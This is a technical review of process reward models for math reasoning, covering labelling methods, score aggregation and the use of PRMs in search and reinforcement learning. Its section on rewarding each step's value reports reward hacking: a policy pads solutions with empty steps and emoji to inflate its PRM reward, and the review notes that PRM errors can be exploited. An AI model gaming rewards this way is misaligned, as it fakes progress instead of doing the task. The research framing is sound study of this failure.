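Best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer, even if the reasoning is flawed. Suppose all eight solutions to an olympiad problem contain a wrong step, but one still reaches the right answer. A PRM that detects every mistake gives all eight low scores, so its choice is close to random and is right about one time in eight. A PRM that misses the mistake in the solution with the right answer, but detects that the other seven are wrong, picks the right answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that tolerating such flawed solutions inflates the best-of-N scores of PRMs that are poor at checking reasoning.

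A strict PRM loses no accuracy if one of the eight solutions is sound, because it can choose that one. Tolerance should therefore help most on hard problems, where sound solutions are scarce and more of the solutions with right answers have flawed reasoning. But on OlympiadBench, the human-labelled model did slightly better than the rollout-trained one. The mechanism is plausible, but these results don't show that it caused the reversal.

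A PRM can be good at both finding errors and choosing answers. Zhang and colleagues' later 7-billion-parameter "consensus" PRM, trained only where rollouts and a judge agreed, finds errors far better than these four models. It also averages 67.6% in the best-of-8 test and beats the majority vote on all seven sets.

A test without a trained PRM suggests that how a model's judgments are used to choose a solution also matters. Zhang and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model, to mark each step right or wrong, and chose the solution with the highest share of right steps. This method scored 65.3%, while having the same model compare solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament scored 67.6%. That difference is larger than any between the four sources of labels.

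### Combining the step scores

Best-of-N selection with a PRM needs a rule for combining the step scores into one score per solution. The usual choices are the minimum, the product and the last score, and the right one depends on what the step scores estimate.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the product of the scores gives the probability that the whole solution is valid. The minimum is a rougher measure because it depends only on the weakest step, regardless of the solution's length. Ten steps scored 0.95 have a product of 0.60, and four steps scored 0.9 have a product of 0.66, so the shorter solution ranks higher by product but lower by minimum. The last score alone would be a poor guide, because a final step can follow correctly from an earlier mistake.

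If the scores are values, the last one should be enough, because it already takes every earlier step into account. The minimum would penalise a solution for passing through a point where the completer usually fails, even if this solution got past it.

Suppose a policy writes two three-step solutions to a geometry problem. Solution A restates the problem in complex numbers, which the completer handles badly, but then does the algebra correctly. Solution B uses ordinary coordinates and makes some doubtful simplifications. The scores are invented:

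| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

If these scores are values, A has a 95% chance of being right and B a 60% chance, so A is the better choice. Ranking by the last score picks A, but ranking by the minimum or the product picks B. If the scores are instead judgments of step correctness, A's first step is probably wrong. The chance that every step is correct is then 17% for A and 34% for B, so B is the better choice.

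Ranking solutions by their last score can also suit a PRM that judges correctness, if each judgment covers the whole prefix. Gan, Zhou and colleagues use a PRM that estimates whether any error remains unresolved, and they rank solutions by its final score. On MATH500, its average accuracy across six policies and 8 to 128 samples was slightly higher than the consensus PRM's. Both models learned partly from step judgments, so this comparison doesn't test rollout labels.

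Zhang and colleagues tried all three rules. They report that the last score worked significantly better for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a judge. Their detailed averages are more mixed:

| PRM | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released with *Math-Shepherd* | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
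| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen, trained on *Math-Shepherd* data | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen, trained on PRM800K | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen, consensus labels | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The first four models in the table learned from rollouts, and the last score is best for only one of them. Much of this is due to MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which both RLHFlow models score 5.5 points lower with the last score than with the product. Without that set, the last score is best for three of the four. On OlympiadBench it is best for all four, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. But when Zhang and colleagues switched to a 72-billion-parameter policy, it did not have the highest average for any of them. These results give the theory some support on hard mathematics, but it is not a reliable rule for choosing among solutions in general.

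Where the last score works best, the rollout-trained PRM is acting as an ORM. The choice depends only on the final step's score, whose training label was the outcome. The intermediate labels may still have helped during training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing by the last score departs from the original purpose of a PRM.

### Low scores on the final step

The minimum rule can have a similar effect if the lowest score usually falls on the final step. Zhang and colleagues found that the lowest score fell there in over 40% of responses for four public PRMs: the one released with *Math-Shepherd*, a 7-billion-parameter model from Skywork, and two versions of EurusPRM. The share was much lower for their own consensus PRMs. They conclude that optimising PRMs for best-of-N had shifted them from assessing the process towards assessing the outcome.

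The two EurusPRM models derive their step rewards from a model trained on labels for whole solutions rather than on rollouts. So the pattern isn't specific to rollout labels, though every model known to show it was trained using final answers.

For these PRMs, choosing by the minimum often means choosing by the score of the last step. That doesn't make the earlier scores uninformative, because an accurate value function should also tend to be lowest at the end of a wrong solution. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, prove this on the assumption that success is more likely from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. Suppose a solution already contains a mistake, and the policy has probability p of repairing it at the next step. Let g be the chance of success after a repair and b the chance if the next step is wrong too. The current value is

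pg + (1 − p)b

If the next step is wrong, the value falls by p(g − b), to b. Each further wrong step removes another chance for repair. Li and Li checked this by having Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generate 32 rollouts from each step of 256 solutions. They found that rollouts from later wrong steps generally succeeded less often than rollouts from earlier ones.

They also give the scores that a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels assigned to each step of a seven-step solution of x = √(11 − 2x) + 4. The scores are 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.63, 0.58, 0.49 and 0.40. The lowest score is on the final step, so this solution would count as outcome-like behaviour in Zhang and colleagues' measure. But the largest drop is at step 4, which contains a sign error.

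Wrong answers should also account for some of the 40%. In *SCAN*'s tests on four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 66.7% when it wrote one solution per problem, so about a third of its answers were wrong. If the lowest score fell on the last step in all the wrong solutions and none of the right ones, the share would be about a third. The reported share is higher, but the difference doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. Separate figures for right and wrong answers would be more informative, since a value function should seldom be lowest at the end of a solution that reaches the right answer.

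Optimising for best-of-N isn't needed to explain the pattern either, because the last step's rollout label is the solution's outcome whatever test the developers use later. Zhang and colleagues also discarded the steps after a mistake, so the consensus PRMs had no examples from which to learn to keep lowering the score.

### Larger samples and later tests

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that selecting solutions with PRMs typically beats both selecting with ORMs and majority voting. The original *Math-Shepherd* results agree, but the survey's conclusion overstates how well rollout-trained PRMs do with stronger policies.

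Li and Li trained an ORM and a PRM on the *Math-Shepherd* data, both from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. They ranked solutions to MATH500 problems by the PRM's lowest step score. Given 128 solutions per problem from a Mistral-7B policy, the PRM picked a correct one for 42.0% of problems and the ORM for 38.2%. With solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the PRM fell to 39.8% and the ORM reached 43.2%. The PRM had done better, at 43.6%, with just eight of Llama's solutions per problem. A larger sample is more likely to contain a correct solution, but it also raises the chance of including a wrong one that the PRM overrates.

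Llama's solutions probably differed from the PRM's training data, which came from much smaller models. Peiyi Wang and colleagues gave much the same mismatch as a reason PRM800K performed poorly with their own policies.

The training loss also matters. Li and Li used the same labels to train a model to rank steps instead of classifying each one separately. Their loss pushes the scores of wrong steps well below those of correct ones and makes scores rise over a run of correct steps. With 128 Llama solutions, this model reached 51.4%, or 47.8% with a different setting for the gap between correct and wrong steps. The labels therefore don't fully explain the ordinary PRM's poor result.

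Zhang and colleagues also repeated their best-of-8 test with the 72-billion-parameter version of their policy. The majority vote averaged 70.2%, the Qwen PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data 69.5%, and the one trained on PRM800K 69.4%. They then sampled 64 solutions from the smaller policy, on a somewhat different group of test sets. The vote scored 56.3% and the two PRMs 54.9% and 55.2%, while a 72-billion-parameter ORM scored 60.5% and a consensus PRM of the same size 59.2%. These tests compared voting with reward models but didn't combine them, so they don't show whether a weighted vote would have done better than either.

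*SCAN* re-scored several public PRMs on the same set of solutions from the smaller Qwen policy. The two RLHFlow models, which use only rollout labels, averaged 68.7% and 69.0%, compared with 68.7% for majority voting and 70.1% for the consensus PRM. They beat voting by at most 0.3 points, even though their method requires millions of rollouts.

In 2026, *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* reported a larger gap between types of automatic label. Choosing among eight solutions from Qwen3-4B-Base to each MATH500 problem, a PRM trained on rollout success rates picked a correct one on 45.4% of problems. A PRM whose labels also included the change in success rate at each step scored 47.2%, and one trained on the paper's own labels, which measure how far a step moves a model towards the known answer, scored 50.4%. The test ranked solutions by their average step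 score, which may account for part of the rollout labels' deficit. Averaging suits labels that measure each step's contribution, because contributions add up over a solution, but a solution that looked promising until its last step can still have a high average predicted success rate.

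## Can the labels be repaired without human judges?

Researchers have found several ways to improve on plain rollout labels without human judges, and the best models trained this way find errors about as well as models trained on human labels. How much a repair helps depends on the information it adds. Estimating rollout success more accurately does little for error detection, because even an exact success rate can be a poor guide to whether a step is correct. Having a language model or proof checker judge the steps helps much more. The highest scores come from a 2026 method that uses only final outcomes and no rollouts, but it starts from a language model that can already check steps when prompted.

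### Better estimates of rollout success

Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of the completer's success rate, so one option is to draw more for the prefixes that need them. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) draw six from each prefix and add more, up to 32, while the estimate remains uncertain. They group the rollouts by length and by the completer's confidence, then average the groups' success rates, weighted by group size. This average equals the overall fraction of successes, so the label is an ordinary soft label and the grouping affects only how many rollouts each prefix gets. With the resulting PRM, the policy GLM-4-9B reached 76.2% on MATH500. But they report that their training problems came partly from MATH500, so this score may not measure performance on new problems.

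Another option is to get more out of rollouts that already exist. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, use the fact that a prefix's value equals the average value one step later, if the completer chooses that step. The soft label of the next step is therefore a second estimate of the current value, and they mix the two:

new label = c × (soft label at this step) + (1 − c) × (soft label at the next step)

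With a suitable weight c, the mixture varies less than either label alone. In a simulation, mixing made eight rollouts about as precise as ten. When verifiers chose among 32 solutions to each MATH500 problem, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.8% for the one built on a DeepSeek model but stayed at 29.0% for the one built on a Qwen model.

The mixture is right only on average over the next steps the completer might take. In the pens example, step 2 is correct and has a soft label of 0.75, while step 3 contains the mistake and has a soft label of 0.125. With c = 0.9, the error in step 3 lowers the label for step 2 to about 0.69. Over many solutions, such falls and rises cancel out in the estimate of value, but they make it harder for a PRM meant to locate mistakes to distinguish the last good step from the first bad one.

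*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* takes a different approach and trains a model to predict how far to trust its own score. For each step, the model, BetaPRM, outputs the completer's expected success rate, μ, and a concentration, κ, which is higher when the model is more confident. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is. Its mean is μ and its standard deviation is

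√(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

Training looks for the μ and κ that make the observed number of successes most probable. If M of N rollouts succeed, that probability is

P(M) = (N choose M) × B(M + μκ, N − M + (1 − μ)κ) / B(μκ, (1 − μ)κ)

where B is the Beta function. The formula takes the ordinary binomial probability of M successes and averages it over all the success rates on the curve.

Suppose the model predicts a success rate of 0.75 for a prefix with eight rollouts. If κ is 4, six successes have a probability of 17% and one success has a probability of 1.8%. If κ is extremely large, these probabilities become 31% and 0.04%. Training therefore rewards high confidence when the count is close to the prediction and penalizes it heavily when it is not. BetaPRM adds a separate penalty on high confidence when the predicted rate μ is far from the observed rate M/N.

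The score still estimates the completer's success rate from a prefix, as it does with soft labels. If the true rate is q, the count M follows a binomial distribution with rate q. The average log-probability of the count is highest when the predicted distribution matches this binomial, which happens when μ = q and κ grows without limit.

A real model cannot distinguish every prefix, so κ also reflects how much success rates vary among the prefixes that it cannot distinguish. If the completer consistently repairs a certain kind of wrong step nine times out of ten, the ideal output for that step is a score of 0.9 with high confidence. "Reliability" here means how reliable the forecast about rollouts is. Learning κ takes at least two rollouts from the same prefix, because with N = 1 the formula reduces to μ for a success and 1 − μ for a failure, neither of which depends on κ.

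The results fit this analysis. On questions about images, with labels from 16 rollouts per step, BetaPRM improved best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over an ordinary PRM, depending on the base model. Its scores for detecting wrong steps changed by between −0.6 and +1.2 points. Some of the best-of-16 gain may come from the selection rule, since only BetaPRM's rule penalised solutions with many uncertain steps. Using the confidence estimates to stop sampling as soon as one solution was reliably ahead, and otherwise to resume from a doubtful step, reduced token use by 17% to 34% and raised accuracy slightly.

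### Adding a judgment of the step

Zhang and colleagues developed consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if its rollout labels and a language-model judge agree on where the first error is. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions they had labelled with both methods.

Agreement between the two methods is useful because they tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose each is right about the first error in 60% of solutions, their mistakes are independent, and they give the same wrong answer in 10% of the cases where both are wrong. They then agree on 37.6% of solutions, and 96% of the labels they agree on are correct. If the methods tend to make the same mistakes, the filter removes fewer wrong labels.

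In the experiment with 860,000 solutions, a model trained on the filtered data found errors much better than one trained on the full set of rollout labels, but only about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000. The filter therefore mainly reduced the amount of training data needed. It had a bigger effect in a larger experiment, where it kept about half of 3 million samples. The 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues built with the filter and released averaged 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 40.2 for a similar model built without it. Their PRM also beat the judge, which scored 61.2.

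Hard and soft labels performed about equally well on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues argue that a soft label below 1 for a correct step makes it harder for the model to separate correct steps from wrong ones. Once a judge has confirmed that a step is valid, a soft label of 0.2 mostly reflects the completer's difficulty with the problem.

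As a side effect, the filter probably removes most solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Rollouts from such a solution often succeed at every step, so the hard labels show no error, while a careful judge finds one. The released model still located more than half of such errors on *ProcessBench*. Presumably it learned to recognise invalid steps from solutions where they did change the answer, and this ability carried over to solutions where they did not.

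### Correcting labels instead of discarding them

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* keeps the solutions and changes their labels. Its first correction counts a rollout as a failure if it succeeded by correcting itself, which addresses wrong steps with high labels. Correct steps with low labels are harder to repair this way, because a rollout that goes wrong later gives no evidence about whether the earlier step was valid.

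For these, the method uses the PRM's own predictions. It trains a PRM, has it score every step in the training data, and compares the scores with the labels. Where the two differ by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label. A new PRM then trains on the revised labels, and the cycle repeats. This can work if most labels are correct, because the model learns the general pattern and its scores tend to differ from labels that don't fit that pattern.

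The dataset contained about 128,000 solutions and a million steps. On *ProcessBench*, a PRM trained on the original hard labels averaged 30.4. Removing the self-corrected successes raised this to 44.3, and relabelling raised it to 57.4. The same changes raised the PRM's best-of-8 accuracy from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%, about the same as majority voting (75.8%).

The OlympiadBench results show what changed:

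| Training labels | Errors located | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 12.6% | 60.1% |
| Self-corrected successes removed | 22.5% | 61.2% |
| After relabelling | 35.8% | 60.5% |

The corrected model found almost three times as many errors, but it still raised false alarms on about four in ten correct solutions. Systematic label errors would likely produce this result. If correct steps in hard problems usually have low labels, the PRM learns to give such steps low scores. The scores and labels then agree, so the relabelling rule leaves both unchanged. On Omni-MATH, however, the share of correct solutions passed rose from 54.6% to 61.9%, so the method repaired some of these labels.

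### Labels from a proof checker

A formal proof checker can replace both the rollouts and the final answer. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, had Claude models write proofs in which every step appears twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean. The models had one attempt and saw no feedback from Lean, so the mistakes were their own. Steps before the first one that Lean rejects are labeled correct, and the rest are labeled incorrect. In one proof, a model claimed without justification in step 5 that conjugating x by y leaves x unchanged. Lean rejected that step, so steps 1 to 4 were labeled correct and steps 5 and 6 incorrect.

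The verifier trains only on the ordinary-language steps and their labels, so it can check a new proof without Lean. The dataset has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps. The usual form of rollout labelling could not have produced these labels, because a proof has no final answer to compare with a reference.

The main difficulty is that Lean can reject a mathematically sound step, for example because the model formalized it badly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use another language-model call to separate these failures from mathematical errors, and they keep an incorrect proof only if its first failure seems mathematical. They had Claude Opus 5 check a sample without seeing the labels. In each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound. About half of the incorrect proofs they keep fall into these two classes. If the judge was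 right and the sample was typical, more than a fifth of the steps labeled as first errors in those kept proofs are sound.

Even so, the labels were useful. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on their data and another on PRM800K, using the same method and number of updates for both.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean labels |
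|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| *Hard2Verify* | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench (first error) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| *ProcessBench* | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The Lean-trained verifier won on every benchmark except *ProcessBench*, where training barely helped it. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same pipeline as the verifier's training data, so the results on the other benchmarks are better evidence. They suggest that each verifier did best on material like its training data, since *Hard2Verify* and IMO-GradingBench contain long proofs and *ProcessBench* contains short solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of Lean's labels from that of training on proofs.

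An earlier method, FoVer, trains PRMs on reasoning already written in a formal language, using labels from the automated tools Z3 and Isabelle, and then tests them on reasoning in ordinary language. This avoids mismatches between the formal and ordinary-language versions of a step, but the PRMs never train on the kind of text they have to judge.

### Step scores from whole-solution labels

The remaining approach is to drop rollouts and try to get step judgments from ordinary outcome labels. It goes back to Uesato and colleagues, whose ORM matched human step labels surprisingly well. They suspected that recognising correct steps was easier for the model than working out the final answer. If so, a model trained to predict outcomes can also learn to check steps. But a model that agrees with human labels on most steps may still be unable to locate mistakes, and later models trained this way have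 mostly been poor at it.

Implicit PRMs, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, derive step scores from an ORM with a special form. The method starts with two copies of a language model and trains one of them, keeping the other as a fixed reference. The reward for a complete solution y is

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to the solution, and β is a constant. Training raises r for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the others. Since a solution's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, the logarithm splits r into a sum with one term per step. Each term is that step's reward. A step that the trained model considers half as likely as the reference model does gets a reward of β log ½, or about −0.69β.

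The sum of the rewards up to a given step equals

β log E[exp(r / β)]

where E is the average over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. This is a kind of value function, weighted towards the continuations with the highest rewards. Implicit PRMs therefore still estimate how a solution will turn out, although no one has to run rollouts to label the steps.

PRIME, a reinforcement learning method from Cui and colleagues (2025), uses these rewards to train a policy. Training the reward model requires only checking final answers, so PRIME can keep updating it on the policy's latest solutions.

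Implicit PRMs have not been good at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues measured averages of 31.2 and 31.3 on *ProcessBench* for the two EurusPRM models, which are implicit PRMs. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists 34.5 and 46.6 for the same models, presumably because the testers turned scores into predicted errors differently. Fan and colleagues also retrained an implicit PRM from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 197,000 solutions, and it averaged 41.5. AutoPSV, which looks for changes in an outcome-trained verifier's confidence from step to step, averaged 45.3. A PRM trained from the same base model with *SCAN*'s cleaned-up rollout labels averaged 61.7. Outcomes alone therefore gave worse step scores than rollouts in this comparison.

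### Rewarding a verifier only for its final verdict

Fan and colleagues got a very different result by having the verifier write out its reasoning before it answers. Their method, TIPS, has a language model read a solution, write out its reasoning, label every step as valid or invalid, and then predict whether the answer is correct. The reward is 1 if this prediction is right and 0 if wrong, so nothing in training checks the step labels.

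For each solution, the model writes several responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. This reinforces each of those responses as a whole, including its reasoning and step labels. If responses that catch the real mistake are more likely to reach the right verdict, training will favour that kind of checking.

Language models already do some of this checking when asked about the outcome. Fan and colleagues give the example of a solution in which 0 raised to a huge power equals 1, on the grounds that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. An untrained Qwen3-4B model identified the mix-up between base and exponent, marked that step as invalid and rejected the answer.

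With only 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions, TIPS raised the *ProcessBench* average of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 from 60.3 to 85.2. A related model without built-in extended reasoning rose from 63.8 to 77.7. The 85.2 exceeds the score of every trained PRM in Fan and colleagues' comparison but is below o1-mini's 87.9. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' verifier reached a similar score, 83.0, after training on PRM800K's human labels. That verifier used a similar base model and also reasoned before answering, so how a verifier works may matter as much as the source of its labels.

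Part of the gain may come from the model learning how to report its judgments rather than how to make better ones. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' tests, an earlier Qwen3-4B model scored 74.3 before any training, with a different prompt. The starting score of 60.3 may therefore understate what the base model could already do.

Better problem-solving alone is a less likely explanation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also trained their base model to solve problems by rewarding correct final answers. Its accuracy on new problems of the same kind rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its *ProcessBench* score fell from 74.3 to 71.2. Training a model to judge other solutions therefore seems to develop an ability that it doesn't gain from learning to write solutions.

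The TIPS verifier also does more than detect wrong answers. In the Omni-MATH part of *ProcessBench*, 500 flawed solutions have wrong answers and 259 have right ones. A verifier that located every error in the first group, missed every error in the second, and passed every fully correct solution would find 66% of the errors and have an F1 of 79.4. The TIPS verifier scored 80.0, so it must have located some errors in the second group. It probably found a good number of them, since it surely missed some errors in the first group or rejected some correct solutions.

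### When predicting the outcome requires checking the steps

Fan and colleagues explain their result with a formula from information theory. Let D be the true outcome, Y the true step labels, R what the model represents internally before it starts to reason, and Z the reasoning it writes. If P_e is the share of wrong verdicts, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when every step label is known.

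Suppose the outcome has a 50% chance of being correct before reasoning, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the verifier is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the step labels also leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps.

This guarantee is limited because a yes-or-no outcome carries at most 1 bit, so the right side can never exceed 1. Finding the first error in a ten-step solution means choosing among eleven possibilities, counting "no error", which takes about 3.5 bits if all are equally likely. A verifier could therefore satisfy the formula by learning only whether a solution contains a mistake. The ability to locate the mistake must come largely from how the language model already reasons about mathematics.

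Fan and colleagues' experiments support this. Training improved the model's *ProcessBench* score by 13.9 points when it reasoned before outputting its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it didn't. This may also help explain why implicit PRMs do badly, since they score each step without writing any analysis.

Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised PRM gets its definition of a valid step from a language model's estimates of where errors are plausible, while Gan, Zhou and colleagues' mixed training gets it from a small share of human labels. TIPS gets the definition from its prompt and from what the base model learned earlier, and it uses outcomes only to select among judgments the model can already make.

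Outcome training can therefore teach a model to judge steps when the model already has some ability to check them and cannot predict the outcome well without doing so. The second condition fails if, for instance, wrong solutions tend to be longer or clumsier, because the model can then predict many outcomes from appearance alone.

It also fails if outcomes depend only loosely on individual steps. Fan and colleagues tested TIPS on agents (language models that use tools over many turns), which can fail a task because of an action they never took. Accuracy at finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, far less than in mathematics, and one model got worse on one of the four task sets. A milder form of this problem occurs in mathematics when a wrong step leads to a right answer, because a verifier that detects the mistake and rejects the solution loses its reward.

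The need for an existing ability to check steps is clearest in a comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a counterpart trained on the reasoning of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The counterpart's outcome predictions and step judgments improved together. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's outcome predictions improved quickly, but its *ProcessBench* score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suggest that it learned to tell whether a solution was wrong without properly checking the steps. Tracking only outcome accuracy would have missed this decline. As a safeguard that needs no step labels, they suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the model's responses start getting shorter.

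## What happens when the scores steer search and training?

Best-of-N uses a PRM only to choose among finished solutions. The scores can also guide search, by determining which partial solutions to continue, and training, by serving as rewards in reinforcement learning. In both cases, the results depend heavily on whether a step is scored by its value or by how much it changes the value. In training, rewarding each step's value can make the policy pad its solutions, while the simplest ways of rewarding the change amount to outcome supervision.

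### Choosing which steps to continue

Beam search keeps a fixed number of prefixes, called the beam. In each round, the policy writes several candidate next steps from every prefix in the beam. A PRM scores the results, and the program keeps the highest-scoring ones.

Setlur and colleagues argue that ranking by value can discard the wrong steps. In their example, the beam holds two prefixes. A step from one lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step from the other raises it by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one, because the harmful step starts from a more promising prefix. The table fills in the example with invented values.

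| Starting prefix | Value before the step | Value after the step | Change | Value after plus change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

If the search can keep only two candidates, ranking by value keeps both continuations of A and drops B, while ranking by the last column keeps one continuation of each. Ranking by the change in value alone would favour steps that partly rescue prefixes with little chance of success, so Setlur and colleagues add a multiple of the change to the value.

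In this example, ranking by value works better if the values are exact and the policy finishes each surviving prefix once. Keeping 0.65 and 0.55 gives an 84% chance of at least one right answer, compared with 82.5% for 0.65 and 0.50. The case for counting progress depends on the limits of these values. They measure the chance of success when the policy continues unguided, without any improvement from more search. They are also estimates, and if the PRM overrates A, it probably overrates both of A's continuations. Setlur and colleagues stress exploration, because narrowing the beam to one prefix early leaves few different approaches.

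They tested the idea on Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with the added progress term was over 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among finished solutions. Some of that gain comes from the search itself, but they report that adding the progress term made search eight times as compute-efficient as beam search on values alone. They measured progress in these tests with a separate model, for reasons that are easier to see in training.

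### Rewarding the value of every step

Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer gives the policy a single reward, at the end of the solution. A PRM can add a reward after every step, and the simplest rule is to use each step's score as its reward.

Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter policies using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Their PRM gave a reward at the end of each step. For comparison, they also ran PPO with an ORM that gave one reward per solution.

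| Policy and test set | Before PPO | PPO with ORM | PPO with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |

Policies trained with step rewards scored higher in every comparison, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Both rewards compared were learned, however. The training problems had reference answers, so the answer check was also available as a reward, but the table includes no policy trained on it with PPO.

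Using the value as the reward at every step also has a flaw that didn't show up in this experiment. The total reward is the sum of the scores, so ten steps at 0.9 total 9, while three steps at 0.95 total 2.85. The longer solution gets about three times the reward even though the shorter one is more likely to be right. More accurate scores wouldn't fix this, because a useless step that leaves the value of a prefix at 0.9 adds another 0.9 even with a perfect value function. A perfect judge of step correctness would also reward the useless step, as long as it was valid. In Peiyi Wang and colleagues' runs, a 512-token limit and a penalty for drifting from the original policy probably left little room for padding.

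Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 policy padded its solution after training on the answer check plus a PRM that had learned from hard rollout labels. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), followed by a long run of single words and emoji. Even steps that scored only 0.12 added to the total, which reached 146.

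In the main experiments, a correct answer earned a reward of 5, so six empty steps scored at 0.9 each earned more than solving the problem. After one pass through the training data, accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2%. Training with the answer check alone raised it to 30.6%, and adding an ORM to the check made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that an ORM adds nothing when the true outcome is available. If so, the ORM is a weak baseline in the *Math-Shepherd* table.

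A different formula can remove the incentive to pad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines a step reward as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. This is never positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. Ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each total −1.05, and three at 0.95 total −0.15. One of Gao and colleagues' remedies, Clip, has a similar effect because it subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero. The risk then is that a policy avoids penalties by writing fewer steps.

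### Rewarding the change in value

Suppose that each step earns the value after it minus the value before it. Let V₀ be the value of the bare problem and V₁ to V_H the values after each of H steps. The total reward is

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_H − V_{H−1}) = V_H − V₀

The intermediate values cancel, so the total is the value of the finished solution minus V₀. The first is the outcome, 1 or 0, and V₀ is the same for every solution to the problem. The policy that has the highest total reward is therefore the one that gets the most answers right.

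In the pens example, if the problem has a value of 0.8 before any steps are written, the rewards for the four steps add up to −0.8, the same total as for any other wrong solution. Adding twenty useless steps in the middle would not change the total.

This is a case of potential-based reward shaping, for which Setlur and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. A potential is a function that assigns a number to every state, and the reward for a move is the rise in potential. As long as the end of the solution has a fixed potential, these rewards don't change which policy is best, even if the potential is inaccurate at earlier steps. But this also means the step rewards can't be used to favor sound reasoning, so a solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s earns as much as a valid one.

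With a learned PRM, the final value is also an estimate. If a developer rewards each step only by the change in PRM score, the rewards add up to the last score minus the score for the problem before any steps. The policy then learns to maximise the PRM's last score, as if the PRM were an ORM, and can exploit its mistakes. Using the answer check for the final value makes the total reward depend on the real outcome.

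Gao and colleagues' other remedy, Delta, also uses differences, subtracting the next step's score from the current one. The last step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its own score. In the pens example, the rewards are 0.125, 0.625, 0.125 and 0, with the largest going to the correct step just before the mistake. But PPO credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, and those sums are 0.875, 0.75, 0.125 and 0. For every step except the last, Delta thus adds the step's own score to the outcome reward only once, so later padding can't increase the amount added.

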